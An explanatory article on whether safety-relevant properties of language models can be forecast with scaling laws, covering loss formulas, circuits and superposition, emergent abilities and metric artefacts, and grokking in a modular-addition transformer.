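# Scaling laws for safety: predicting when features, circuits and capability jumps appear as language models grow

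## Scaling laws, circuits and the proposal to extrapolate safety

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that relates some property of an AI system to the system's size, the amount of data it learned from or the computing power used to train it. The best-known scaling laws describe the average error that large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, make when predicting the next piece of a text. This error falls so regularly with size that developers can train a batch of small models, fit a curve and estimate the error of a much larger model before training it. "Scaling laws for safety" is a proposal to measure properties that matter for safety, such as honesty, in small models and extrapolate to larger ones in the same way. Whether this works depends a good deal on whether such properties change gradually or appear suddenly as models grow.

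Chris Olah described the idea in a 2021 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. Olah studies the inner workings of neural networks and had just left OpenAI to help start the AI company Anthropic. He credited the idea to Jared Kaplan, a leading researcher on scaling laws, and warned listeners that he had never worked on the subject himself.

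A model's alignment, meaning how far it does what people want, might be a function of its size and of how much training signal about human preferences its developers gave it. If researchers could fit that function on existing models, they could reason about the safety of models nobody can build yet. Olah complained that safety research always lags behind the newest systems, and a law of this kind would let it get ahead of them. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, described a graph with the amount of human feedback on one axis and how often the system misunderstands people's preferences on the other.

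Olah then extended the idea to a map with model size on one axis and preference signal on the other. He suggested that a boundary, or "phase change", might separate aligned models from unaligned ones on this map, but called this "extremely speculative".

Olah also pointed out that although overall error declines steadily as models grow, particular skills, such as some kinds of arithmetic, seem to improve abruptly. The smooth decline may be the sum of many small, abrupt gains, an idea that theorists have since worked out in detail. Olah took this possibility as a reason to look carefully inside large models, because it leaves more room for surprise than the smooth curve suggests.

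If alignment behaves like the overall error, a curve fitted to small models will give a decent estimate for large ones, but if it behaves like arithmetic, the curve may stay flat right up to the size that matters. Olah gave an example of the second problem. Some of the largest language models of 2021 answered questions wrongly even though other tests showed that they had the right answer available. Nobody could have studied this in smaller models, which struggled to produce coherent sentences, so there was no small-model data to extrapolate from.

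### What a scaling law is

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next, measured in nats. The loss is 0.69 if the model gave that token a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if it gave it 1%. The model's overall loss is the average over a large body of text, and lower is better. The model's size is its number of parameters (also called weights), which are the numbers that training sets.

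Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. For models that had plenty of data and trained nearly to completion, they found

L(N) = (N_c / N)^α, with α ≈ 0.076 and N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10^13.

L is the loss and N is the number of parameters, excluding those in the tables that turn tokens and positions into vectors. The exponent α sets how fast the loss falls as N grows, and the constant N_c sets the height of the curve. N_c has no deeper meaning, since its value depends on how the text is split into tokens. Taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line with slope −0.076, which is why Olah described a scaling law as a straight line on a log-log plot. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. The formula gives a loss of about 2.38 for one billion parameters and 1.99 for ten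 billion.

Taken literally, this formula sends the loss to zero as models grow. That can't be right, because text is partly unpredictable even to a perfect reader, and Kaplan and colleagues said as much. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put in a floor and a separate term for data:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

D is the number of training tokens. E is the entropy of natural text, the loss that even an ideal predictor would still have. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, because even a perfectly trained network of that size falls short of the ideal. B/D^β is the extra loss from stopping training after D tokens. A and B set how large these two terms are, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

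Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data points from one of Hoffmann and colleagues' original figures, refitted the formula and found that the printed coefficients fitted badly. This was partly because of rounding and partly because the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, as one of the 2022 paper's lead authors later confirmed. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

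One can use those to extrapolate by hand. The first example is a model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, well inside the range of the fit. The second has 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the same as Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their advice. The largest models used for the fit had about 16 billion parameters, so this example is well outside the data. The last row has the dimensions of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model trained with about as much computing power as Chinchilla.

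| Parameters and tokens | E | A/N^α | B/D^β | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, 20 billion | 1.8172 | 0.3572 | 0.3557 | 2.5301 |
| 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 1.8172 | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 |
| 280 billion, 300 billion | 1.8172 | 0.0503 | 0.1321 | 1.9996 |

The fourth decimal is included only so that the sums add up. Going from the first row to the second takes about 4,900 times as much computing power, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, and lowers the loss by 0.56 nats. The geometric mean of the probability the model gives to the right token rises from about 8% to about 14%. The formula also predicts a slightly lower loss for Chinchilla than for Gopher, a model four times its size. In tests, Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of The Pile, a large mixed collection of writing.

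The method works within limits that matter to anyone who hopes to borrow it. Kaplan and colleagues had also fitted smooth curves, but their advice was different. Given ten times the computing power, they would have made the model 5.5 times larger and the data 1.8 times larger, while Hoffmann and colleagues would have raised both by the same factor, a little over three. Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the gap to the schedule for reducing the size of training steps, which Kaplan's group had kept the same for short and long runs. Hoffmann and colleagues also noted that many of the earlier models had fewer than 100 million parameters, and that curves fitted to very small models lead to different predictions from curves fitted to larger ones.

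Small errors in the fit can also matter more than they appear to. For the first two rows of the table, the printed coefficients give losses of 2.58 and 1.94, close to the corrected figures. Yet Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the original fit implies about 70 training tokens per parameter as the best use of computing power, while the corrected one implies about 20. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tests the formula more strictly by using smaller runs to predict larger ones. The formula describes the original data well when fitted to all of it, but its predictions get worse as the gap in computing power widens between the runs used for fitting and the runs held back. Measures of honesty are unlikely to extrapolate better than loss, which anyone can measure precisely on a model of any size.

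### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

Olah compared scaling laws to the physics of gases, where a few variables such as temperature and pressure explain most of the behavior and nobody tracks individual particles. His own field, interpretability, studies the individual parts inside a network, which correspond to the particles. Its vocabulary comes largely from work on image recognition, particularly *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which examined a vision network called InceptionV1.

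A *neuron* is a unit that adds up weighted signals from the layer before it and passes on a number called its activation. One family of neurons in InceptionV1 responds to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each neuron in the family responds to a different orientation.

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a floppy ear in a picture of a dog. Olah and colleagues identify features with directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. Sometimes a direction is just one neuron, which is then easy to interpret because it responds to one coherent thing. Such a neuron is called *monosemantic*. Often, though, a direction involves several neurons, and a single neuron can be *polysemantic*, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars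 and cat legs, which have nothing obvious in common.

A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, a car detector in a middle layer of InceptionV1 takes input from earlier features and responds to wheels at the bottom of its input region and car windows at the top. Researchers can see this arrangement in the weights.

The network has a clean car detector, but in the next layer it spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. This is an example of *superposition*, the representation of more features than there are neurons. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still tell which was present, and the network uses one fewer neuron. This is possible because a layer of n neurons has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones.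 Superposition makes the researcher's work much harder, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible relations.

Language models also contain *attention heads*, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies a kind of head that continues repeated patterns. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it finds the token that followed the first "cat" and raises the probability of "sat". This requires a circuit of two heads. A head in an earlier layer attaches to each token a record of the token before it, and the later head searches those records for "cat".

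A *probe* is a simpler tool. To find out whether a model distinguishes true statements from false ones, a researcher might run it on a thousand of each, record the activations at one layer and train a simple classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. If the classifier also works on new statements, the information is present in that layer, but this doesn't show whether the model uses it.

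### Jumps in scores and phase transitions

Two years after Olah's interview, Patel asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, what has happened inside a model that couldn't add and suddenly can. Amodei said that nobody knew, then added, "You can think about these things like circuits snapping into place." The transcript, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, is on Patel's site, and Metacast's podcast listing of the same title (2023) dates the interview to 8 August 2023.

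He qualified this at once. A model's rate of correct sums may jump suddenly, he said, but the probability it gives to the right answer has been climbing since long before that, from one in a million to one in 100,000 to one in a thousand. A test that only marks answers right or wrong would score the model near zero at all three stages, while the loss on the answer would fall from 13.8 nats to 11.5 to 6.9. Patel asked whether the circuit had been there all along and had only grown stronger. Amodei said he didn't know.

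His qualification distinguishes two things that are often both called "emergence". A jump in a score is an abrupt change in a measurement, whatever the cause; the sharp rise in arithmetic scores between smaller and larger versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, is an example. A phase transition, as the term is used here, is an abrupt change in what the network computes. A score can jump without a phase transition, as it would if Amodei's slowly rising probability crossed the threshold for a correct answer. There can also be a phase transition with little visible effect on the measurement, as when the pattern-copying heads form and the training loss shows only a bump that is easy to overlook. Telling these cases apart requires a finer score or a look inside the network, preferably both.

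In physics, "phase transition" has a stricter meaning. It is a sharp change in a material's large-scale behaviour caused by a small change in a control variable, such as temperature. Water freezes at 0 °C, for example, and iron loses its magnetism above about 770 °C. Physicists describe the change with an order parameter, a quantity that distinguishes the phases, such as the iron's magnetisation. The change is perfectly sharp only for infinitely many particles, but a lump of iron has so many that the difference is too small to notice.

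Machine learning uses the phrase loosely. Networks are finite, and nobody has identified an order parameter for most of the changes described this way. The control variable is often training time, which isn't much like temperature, because a training run passes through each moment once and doesn't settle into equilibrium before moving on. Olah's map of aligned and unaligned regimes is closer in form to a physicist's phase diagram, with two control variables and a boundary between regions. But it lacks an order parameter. He didn't say how to measure alignment at each point, and the boundary can't be located without such a measure.

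Amodei said in his interview that loss is predictable, sometimes to several significant figures, while specific abilities are very hard to predict, much as climate averages are easier to forecast than the weather on one day. But he didn't expect alignment or values to emerge from scale at all. He argued that learning to predict text teaches a model facts about the world but doesn't settle what it should value. If he is right, a safety law based on model size alone would predict little, and most of the predictive power would have to come from the preference signal on Olah's second axis.

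### Model size, training time and the size of the tool

"Scale" can refer to several quantities, and people often repeat a result about one as though it were about another. Researchers may compare fully trained models of different sizes, follow one model through training by examining checkpoints (copies of its weights saved along the way), or keep the model fixed and enlarge the tool they use to examine its internals.

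Size and training time aren't interchangeable even for loss. Kaplan and colleagues also fitted a formula with one term for each:

L(N, S) = (N_c / N)^α_N + (S_c / S)^α_S,

where S is the number of training steps (adjusted for the amount of text per step), α_N is again about 0.076, α_S is about 0.76 and S_c about 2,100. For a model of a billion parameters the size term is about 2.4. After 100,000 steps the step term is down to roughly 0.05. Training ten times longer would remove some 0.04 nats. Making the model ten times larger would remove nearly 0.4. A large model partway through training may happen to have the same loss as a small finished one, but it got there by a different route, and nothing in the formula implies that the two contain the same circuits.

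Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training and found that the pattern-copying heads form in a short window early on, in models of every size they examined with more than one layer. The change is sharp when plotted against training time, but a plot against the size of finished models with two or more layers would show no sudden change, because every model already has the heads. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer and found that the time until such a head forms grows with the square of the input length. This is a scaling law for the appearance of a circuit, the sort of thing Olah hoped for, but it relates training time to input length and doesn't predict how large a model must be before the circuit appears.

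Developers tend to give larger models more training data, so a skill that appears only in the largest model of a family might need the extra parameters, the extra tokens, or both. Size alone can be a misleading guide to performance. Gopher, for example, has more parameters than Chinchilla but is worse at predicting text.

The third axis is dictionary size, which researchers choose when they train a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a separate network, trained on a model's activations, that rewrites each pattern of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of candidate features. With a larger dictionary, researchers will usually find features that they missed with a smaller one, even though the model's weights haven't changed. A curve of features found against dictionary size therefore describes the instrument, much as the number of visible stars depends on the width of the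 telescope. If a team applies a small dictionary to a small model and a large dictionary to a large model, and finds more features in the large model, it can't tell how many of the extra features are due to the model and how many are due to the dictionary.

The same caution applies to features and circuits that nobody has found. In 2021 Olah estimated that the largest circuit he and his colleagues had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. Methods for finding circuits lagged so far behind the size of the models that failing to find a circuit was weak evidence that it wasn't there.

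## Sudden jumps in arithmetic and how the choice of score produces them

The standard example of a skill that seems to appear suddenly is GPT-3's arithmetic. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight versions of the model, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and asked each one arithmetic questions in plain English, such as "What is 48 plus 76?" The models had no special training in arithmetic. In the main version of the test, fifty solved examples preceded each question. Each type of problem had 2,000 questions, and an answer counted only if it was exactly right. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

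| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | Two-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0 | 0.15 | 1.35 |
| 350 million | 4.1 | 0.45 | 2.9 |
| 760 million | 3.5 | 0.30 | 2.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5 | 0.55 | 2.85 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | 0.75 | 4.25 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 0.90 | 6.1 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 8.4 | 7.05 |
| 175 billion | 100.0 | 80.4 | 29.2 |

On 2,000 three-digit addition problems, the six smallest models got between 0.15% and 0.9% right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8.4%, and the largest got 80.4%. The largest model solved only about a quarter of the four-digit problems and 9 to 10% of the five-digit ones. Memorization doesn't seem to explain its success on three-digit addition, since Brown and colleagues found only 17 of the 2,000 problems in the training data. Many of its wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that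 the model was attempting the calculation.

The two largest models differ in size by a factor of 13, though, while no other neighbors in the table differ by as much as three, so even a steady climb would look like a jump at the end. The size of the gap also depends on how many examples the prompt includes. On two-digit addition, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 15.4% with no examples, 73.0% with one and 55.5% with fifty, while the largest model scored 76.9%, 99.6% and 100%. The gap is 62 points with no examples but only 27 with one.

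### Emergent abilities and the worry about safety

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) named the pattern in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a chart of score against scale, the score stays near chance up to some threshold and then rises well above it. They also call this a phase transition, meaning a change in the model's observable behavior. Their definition doesn't cover the model's internal workings.

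"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" collects dozens of examples of abilities that appear suddenly as models grow. On an arithmetic test from BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, GPT-3 scores near zero until it reaches 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA, a Google model, until it reaches 68 billion. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects from history to law, models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer do no better than guessing, while models of 70 to 280 billion do much better. TruthfulQA tests whether a model answers truthfully, using questions chosen because GPT-3 tended to get them wrong. All versions of DeepMind's Gopher score at chance on it except the largest, with 280 billion parameters, which scores more than 20% above chance.

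A model's failure at one size can look like a limit of its design. This happened with Word in Context, a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored at chance when given one example. Brown and colleagues suspected the model's architecture or its training objective, and suggested building a different kind of model. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general type with 540 billion parameters, and it scored above chance.

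Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that predictable overall loss encourages developers to build bigger models, because they can be fairly confident that the investment will pay off. But developers can't predict from the loss what a new model will be able to do, so they can't easily foresee the consequences of releasing it. Wei and colleagues extended this safety concern to risks that might appear only in future models, such as inadvertent deception.

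The size at which an ability appears varies between models. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion were near chance, while a PaLM model with only 62 billion was above it, perhaps because of better data. The size needed for arithmetic has fallen much further. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, none fine-tuned for arithmetic, on simple addition and subtraction, and all scored at least 98.5%.

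### How exact matching turns steady progress into a jump

Wei and colleagues recognized, as Amodei did a year later, that the scoring might be partly responsible for the jumps, since a long answer with one wrong digit gets no credit. They checked six emergent BIG-bench tasks and found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. They thought scoring did not fully explain the jumps, partly because jumps also occur on tasks where the model only has to choose between options.

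Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made the objection quantitative. Suppose the right answer is k tokens long, and the model writes one token at a time. If it gets each token right with probability p, given that all the earlier tokens are right, then it gets the whole answer right with probability p^k.

For an answer of five tokens, this gives:

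| Chance that each token is right (p) | Loss per token, in nats | Chance that all five are right (p^5) | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.0003 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

The exact-match score rises slowly when per-token accuracy p is low and steeply as p approaches 1. For a five-token answer, raising p from 0.2 to 0.5 removes an average of one and a half errors but adds only three percentage points to the score. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.95 removes only three quarters of an error but adds 45 points. The slope of p^k is k·p^(k−1), which for five tokens is about 0.3 at p = 0.5 and about 4 at p = 0.95.

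Schaeffer and colleagues then connected this to scaling laws. If the loss on each answer token, L(N), falls as a power law in the number of parameters N, like the overall loss, the chance of getting a token right is e^(−L(N)), and so

accuracy ≈ e^(−k·L(N)).

Under exact matching, the probability of a correct answer falls exponentially with the loss per token multiplied by k, the number of tokens in the answer. To get half the answers right, a model needs a loss of 0.69 nats per token when the answer is one token long, and 0.14 when it is five. Longer answers should therefore become reliable only in larger models, and GPT-3's two-, three- and four-digit sums did improve in that order. The formula gives a smooth curve, which looks like a sudden jump only when there are few models along the steep part and too few test questions to measure the near-zero accuracy on the flat part.

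The formula assumes that every token has the same independent chance of being right, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. Some questions are harder than others, and a missed carry can spoil several digits at once. Suppose p is 1 on half the questions and 0.6 on the other half. The average p is 0.8, for which the formula gives 33% of five-token answers fully right, but the model gets 54%. Such differences in difficulty make the curve rise earlier and less steeply.

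Applying the formula in reverse to GPT-3's scores gives a rough idea of how much the formula explains. If each three-digit sum had an answer of four independent digits, the fourth root of the score would be the chance of getting a digit right. For the eight models in the table, those roots are 0.20, 0.26, 0.23, 0.27, 0.29, 0.31, 0.54 and 0.95. The last increase, nearly tenfold in the original scores, is less than a doubling on this measure. The curve still bends upward, since growing from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters adds 0.11 and the next doubling in size adds 0.23. The values themselves mean little, because GPT-3's tokens aren't single digits and about half the answers are shorter than four digits, but cube roots give a curve of the same shape.

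### Tests on GPT-3, BIG-bench and image models

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the four GPT-3 models then available through OpenAI's interface, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match accuracy on answers of four or five digits showed the familiar jump. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. By this measure, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also generated more test questions and found that even the small models, which had seemed unable to do the tasks, scored above chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^k predicts.

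The evidence for smooth improvement is weaker than it appears in the charts. The four models had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, and no score would reveal an abrupt change within the 26-fold gap between the last two.

For BIG-bench, Schaeffer and colleagues used an "emergence score" from the benchmark's creators. It divides the total change in performance across a family of models by the typical change from one model to the next, calculated as the square root of the median squared change. Eight models that improved in equal steps would get a score of 7, while GPT-3's three-digit addition results from the first table would get 321. The formula uses the order of the models by size but ignores how much they differ in size, so the jump from 13 to 175 billion parameters counts the same as any other step.

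Of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-bench, at most 5 showed possible emergence by this measure. In a separate list that Wei had annotated by hand, more than 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics: exact string match and multiple-choice grade, which gives 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option and 0 otherwise. This percentage would be easier to interpret alongside the share of all BIG-bench results that use these two metrics, since widely used metrics would account for more of the emergent abilities anyway. A more direct test used LaMDA, whose outputs were public. Its jumps under multiple-choice grade disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities.

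"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported emergent abilities. In one experiment, networks of different sizes learned to compress and reconstruct pictures. The average error fell smoothly with size, but counting the pictures whose error fell below a chosen cutoff made an ability seem to appear suddenly. The same happened when a network had to classify several handwritten characters in a row correctly to be scored as correct.

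These experiments show that a metric can create a jump and did so in several well-known cases. Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that they don't rule out emergent abilities in large models, and they couldn't test PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla because those models were private.

One reply is that people often need the whole answer to be right. If the correct sum is 81,564, edit distance gives 11,564 and 81,565 equal credit, although the first is off by 70,000 and the second by 1. A program with one wrong token may not run at all. For someone worried about what a model can do, the jump in complete answers may be what matters, even if the underlying improvement is smooth. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best metric depends on human preferences, which may themselves have thresholds.

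Forecasters can try to extrapolate p and then convert it into the score they care about, but this gets harder as tasks get longer. On a task of 100 tokens, p = 0.99 gives a success rate of 37% and p = 0.995 gives 61%, so an error of half a percentage point in p leads to an error of 24 percentage points in the success rate.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Scores on multiple-choice questions have also been difficult to forecast, even though the model only has to pick a letter instead of writing a long answer. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examines why specific abilities are so much less predictable than pretraining loss. Part of the difficulty is that the grade depends on the probabilities the model assigns to the wrong options as well as the right one.

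Suppose a model assigns 30% probability to the right option on a multiple-choice question and 25%, 25% and 20% to the three wrong ones, so it gets the question right. A larger model assigns 40% to the right option but 45% to a tempting wrong one, and 10% and 5% to the others, so it gets the question wrong. The grade gets worse even though both the loss on the right answer and the Brier score improve, from 1.20 nats to 0.92 and from 0.655 to 0.575 respectively (lower is better for both). To predict the grade, a forecaster would have to predict how the probability of each wrong option changes with model size, and a scaling law for the right answer doesn't predict those changes.

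As models grow, the right answer can come to rank above the wrong ones on many questions at the same model size, or on different questions at different sizes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the general case, in which a hidden score rises gradually with model size s, for example as a·log s + b, and the test counts a success whenever the score exceeds a threshold τ. A single question then flips from failure to success at one particular size, although the hidden score has no jump.

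A benchmark made of very similar questions will produce a sharper jump than a varied one, even if the models improve in exactly the same way. Suppose the hidden score rises by 1 for every tenfold increase in model size, and scores on different questions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The success rate then climbs from about 2% to 98% while the model grows 2.5 times. With a standard deviation of 1, the same climb takes a 10,000-fold increase in size.

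### Thresholds in the pretraining loss

Changing the metric doesn't remove every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) plotted checkpoints' performance on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese, against pretraining loss instead of model size. This let them compare a small model trained for a long time with a large one trained briefly. Accuracy, the probability of the correct option, and the Brier score all began to improve markedly only when the loss fell below a certain level.

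The p^k argument can't explain this, because the answer is a single letter and two of the measures are continuous. A single threshold is also odd for an exam covering dozens of subjects, since there is no obvious reason for law and chemistry to become learnable together. Small models may all lack a more basic skill, such as connecting the letter "C" with the option printed beside it. If so, the threshold would mark when a model learns to take multiple-choice exams, and its knowledge of the subjects might have grown gradually beforehand.

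A threshold in loss is useful for forecasting because loss is what developers can predict. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, regards this change of axis as helping to resolve the dispute. But developers have to train a model past the threshold to find out where it is, and they can't simply apply the same number to a family of models with different training text or tokens. A change that looks sharp when plotted against loss may also look gradual when plotted against model size. In the worked example from the corrected Chinchilla formula, each reduction in loss of a tenth of a nat took, on average, nearly five times as much computing power.

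Later work mostly concludes that the choice of metric explains some jumps but not others. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, finds that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps and leave others, including cases where training runs that differ only in their seed split into two groups. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same moment. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, agrees that the metric explains some cases but also points to sharp changes in continuous scores and internal representations during single training runs, which are evidence about training time rather than model size.

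Another objection is that the ability may not be new, whatever metric is used. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reviews work by Lu and colleagues, who attribute supposed emergent abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning (using examples in the prompt). If they are right, a jump on a particular task may reflect a general improvement in using the prompt. GPT-3's scores with different numbers of examples partly fit this idea, but the largest model solved 76.9% of two-digit additions with no examples, so in-context learning can't fully explain its ability.

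### What a smooth score leaves open

Some of the disagreement is about what "emergence" means. In *Emergence*, a review that begins from physics, McKenzie (2025) defines an emergent property as one that a system has but its individual parts lack. Discontinuity and unpredictability often accompany emergence, but he says that nobody has established whether they are necessary or sufficient for it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) takes its definition from the science of complex systems, where emergence means new higher-level properties that a few variables can describe without the detailed mechanism. By that standard, a jump in accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. To show emergence in arithmetic, one would want to find a compact description of how the network adds.

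*The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) similarly argues about Schaeffer and colleagues' results that some metrics may be sensitive to a new capability and others not, so looking inside the network is the only way to determine whether it has acquired one.

Two models can each get 80% of the digits right in five-digit answers but differ in how many answers they get completely right. If the first model makes independent errors on each digit, only 33% of its answers are completely correct. If the second does four sums out of five perfectly and writes nonsense for the fifth, about 80% of its answers are correct. The models differ on exact match but not on average score per digit, which is a reason to report both scores rather than treat exact match as a distortion. Even with both scores, we can't tell whether the second model uses a general procedure for addition or several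 narrower tricks that happen to cover four fifths of the test.

A smooth rise in p across a family of models is ambiguous in the same way. Every model might use the same procedure, with larger ones carrying it out more reliably. Or there might be many kinds of sum, such as those with no carries, one carry or several, each becoming solvable all at once at a different model size. In the first case, a small model already contains a weak version of what the large one does, and a researcher could study it there. In the second, the small model may have no trace of the procedure that a larger one uses for the hardest sums.

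## Circuits that form abruptly during training

The two abrupt changes that researchers have best explained by looking inside a network both happen within a single training run. In one, a tiny transformer suddenly learns modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. In the other, language models acquire induction heads, the pattern-copying heads described earlier.

### Grokking and addition on a circle

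In grokking, a network memorizes its training examples, fails on new ones for a long time, and then rather suddenly gets those right too. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what one such network computes.

The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs (about 3,800) for training and the rest for testing. The model soon got every training pair right. Its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low until about the 10,000th epoch (a full pass through the training data), then climbed to nearly 100%.

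The network adds by rotation. It places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets the frequency, and it represents the point by its coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa). It then combines two points using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb).

The calculation is easier to follow on a clock face, which has 12 positions instead of 113. With k = 1, each hour is 30°. Adding 9 and 7 starts with their angles, 270° and 210°. The first has cosine 0 and sine −1, and the second has cosine −0.87 and sine −0.5. The first identity gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × (−0.5) = −0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87. Those are the coordinates of 120°, or 4 o'clock, which matches 9 + 7 = 16, or 4 modulo 12.

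The network scores each candidate answer c directly from the coordinates, without converting them back into an angle. The score is proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc). In the clock example, the correct answer, 4, scores 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, its neighbor 5 scores 0.87, and 10, on the opposite side, scores −1.

On a circle with 113 positions, a single frequency can't clearly separate the right answer from the wrong ones, because some wrong answer always scores only about 0.0015 lower. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. But if all five frequencies have equal weight, its total is only 1.4, against 5 for the right answer.

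There is good evidence that the network works this way. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in its output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output makes the loss much worse. Removing everything except the five reduces the loss by 70%, so the remaining frequencies were apparently noise.

### Progress measures

A progress measure is a quantity that changes more smoothly than the score, starts to change before the score jumps, and has a causal link to the jump. Nanda and colleagues used their knowledge of the algorithm to build two. The restricted loss keeps only the five key frequencies in the output, so it measures how well the rotation method would do alone. The excluded loss removes those five frequencies and uses the training pairs, so it measures how well the network would do by memorization.

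| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | still high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During the middle 8,000 epochs, the network gradually replaces its memorized answers with the rotation method, though the ordinary training and test losses stay flat. Test accuracy jumps only in the last phase, after the circuit has formed, because until then the memorized part interferes with the network's answers on new pairs.

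The driving force is probably weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each training step. Both solutions fit the training pairs, but the rotation method uses smaller weights. The networks never grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularization (pressure toward simpler solutions).

The best-understood jump in the field is therefore only partly a phase transition. Accuracy rises abruptly and the memorized solution disappears abruptly, but the circuit itself grows gradually. A researcher with the right measure could have predicted the jump thousands of epochs earlier.

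It is hard to find the right measure before the change happens. Nanda and colleagues identified the five frequencies in the finished network and then went back to the earlier checkpoints. Another of their networks, trained on 40% of the pairs, used frequencies 17, 43, 49 and 55, so frequencies found in one run don't carry over to the next. The researchers had no general way to predict when the change would happen.

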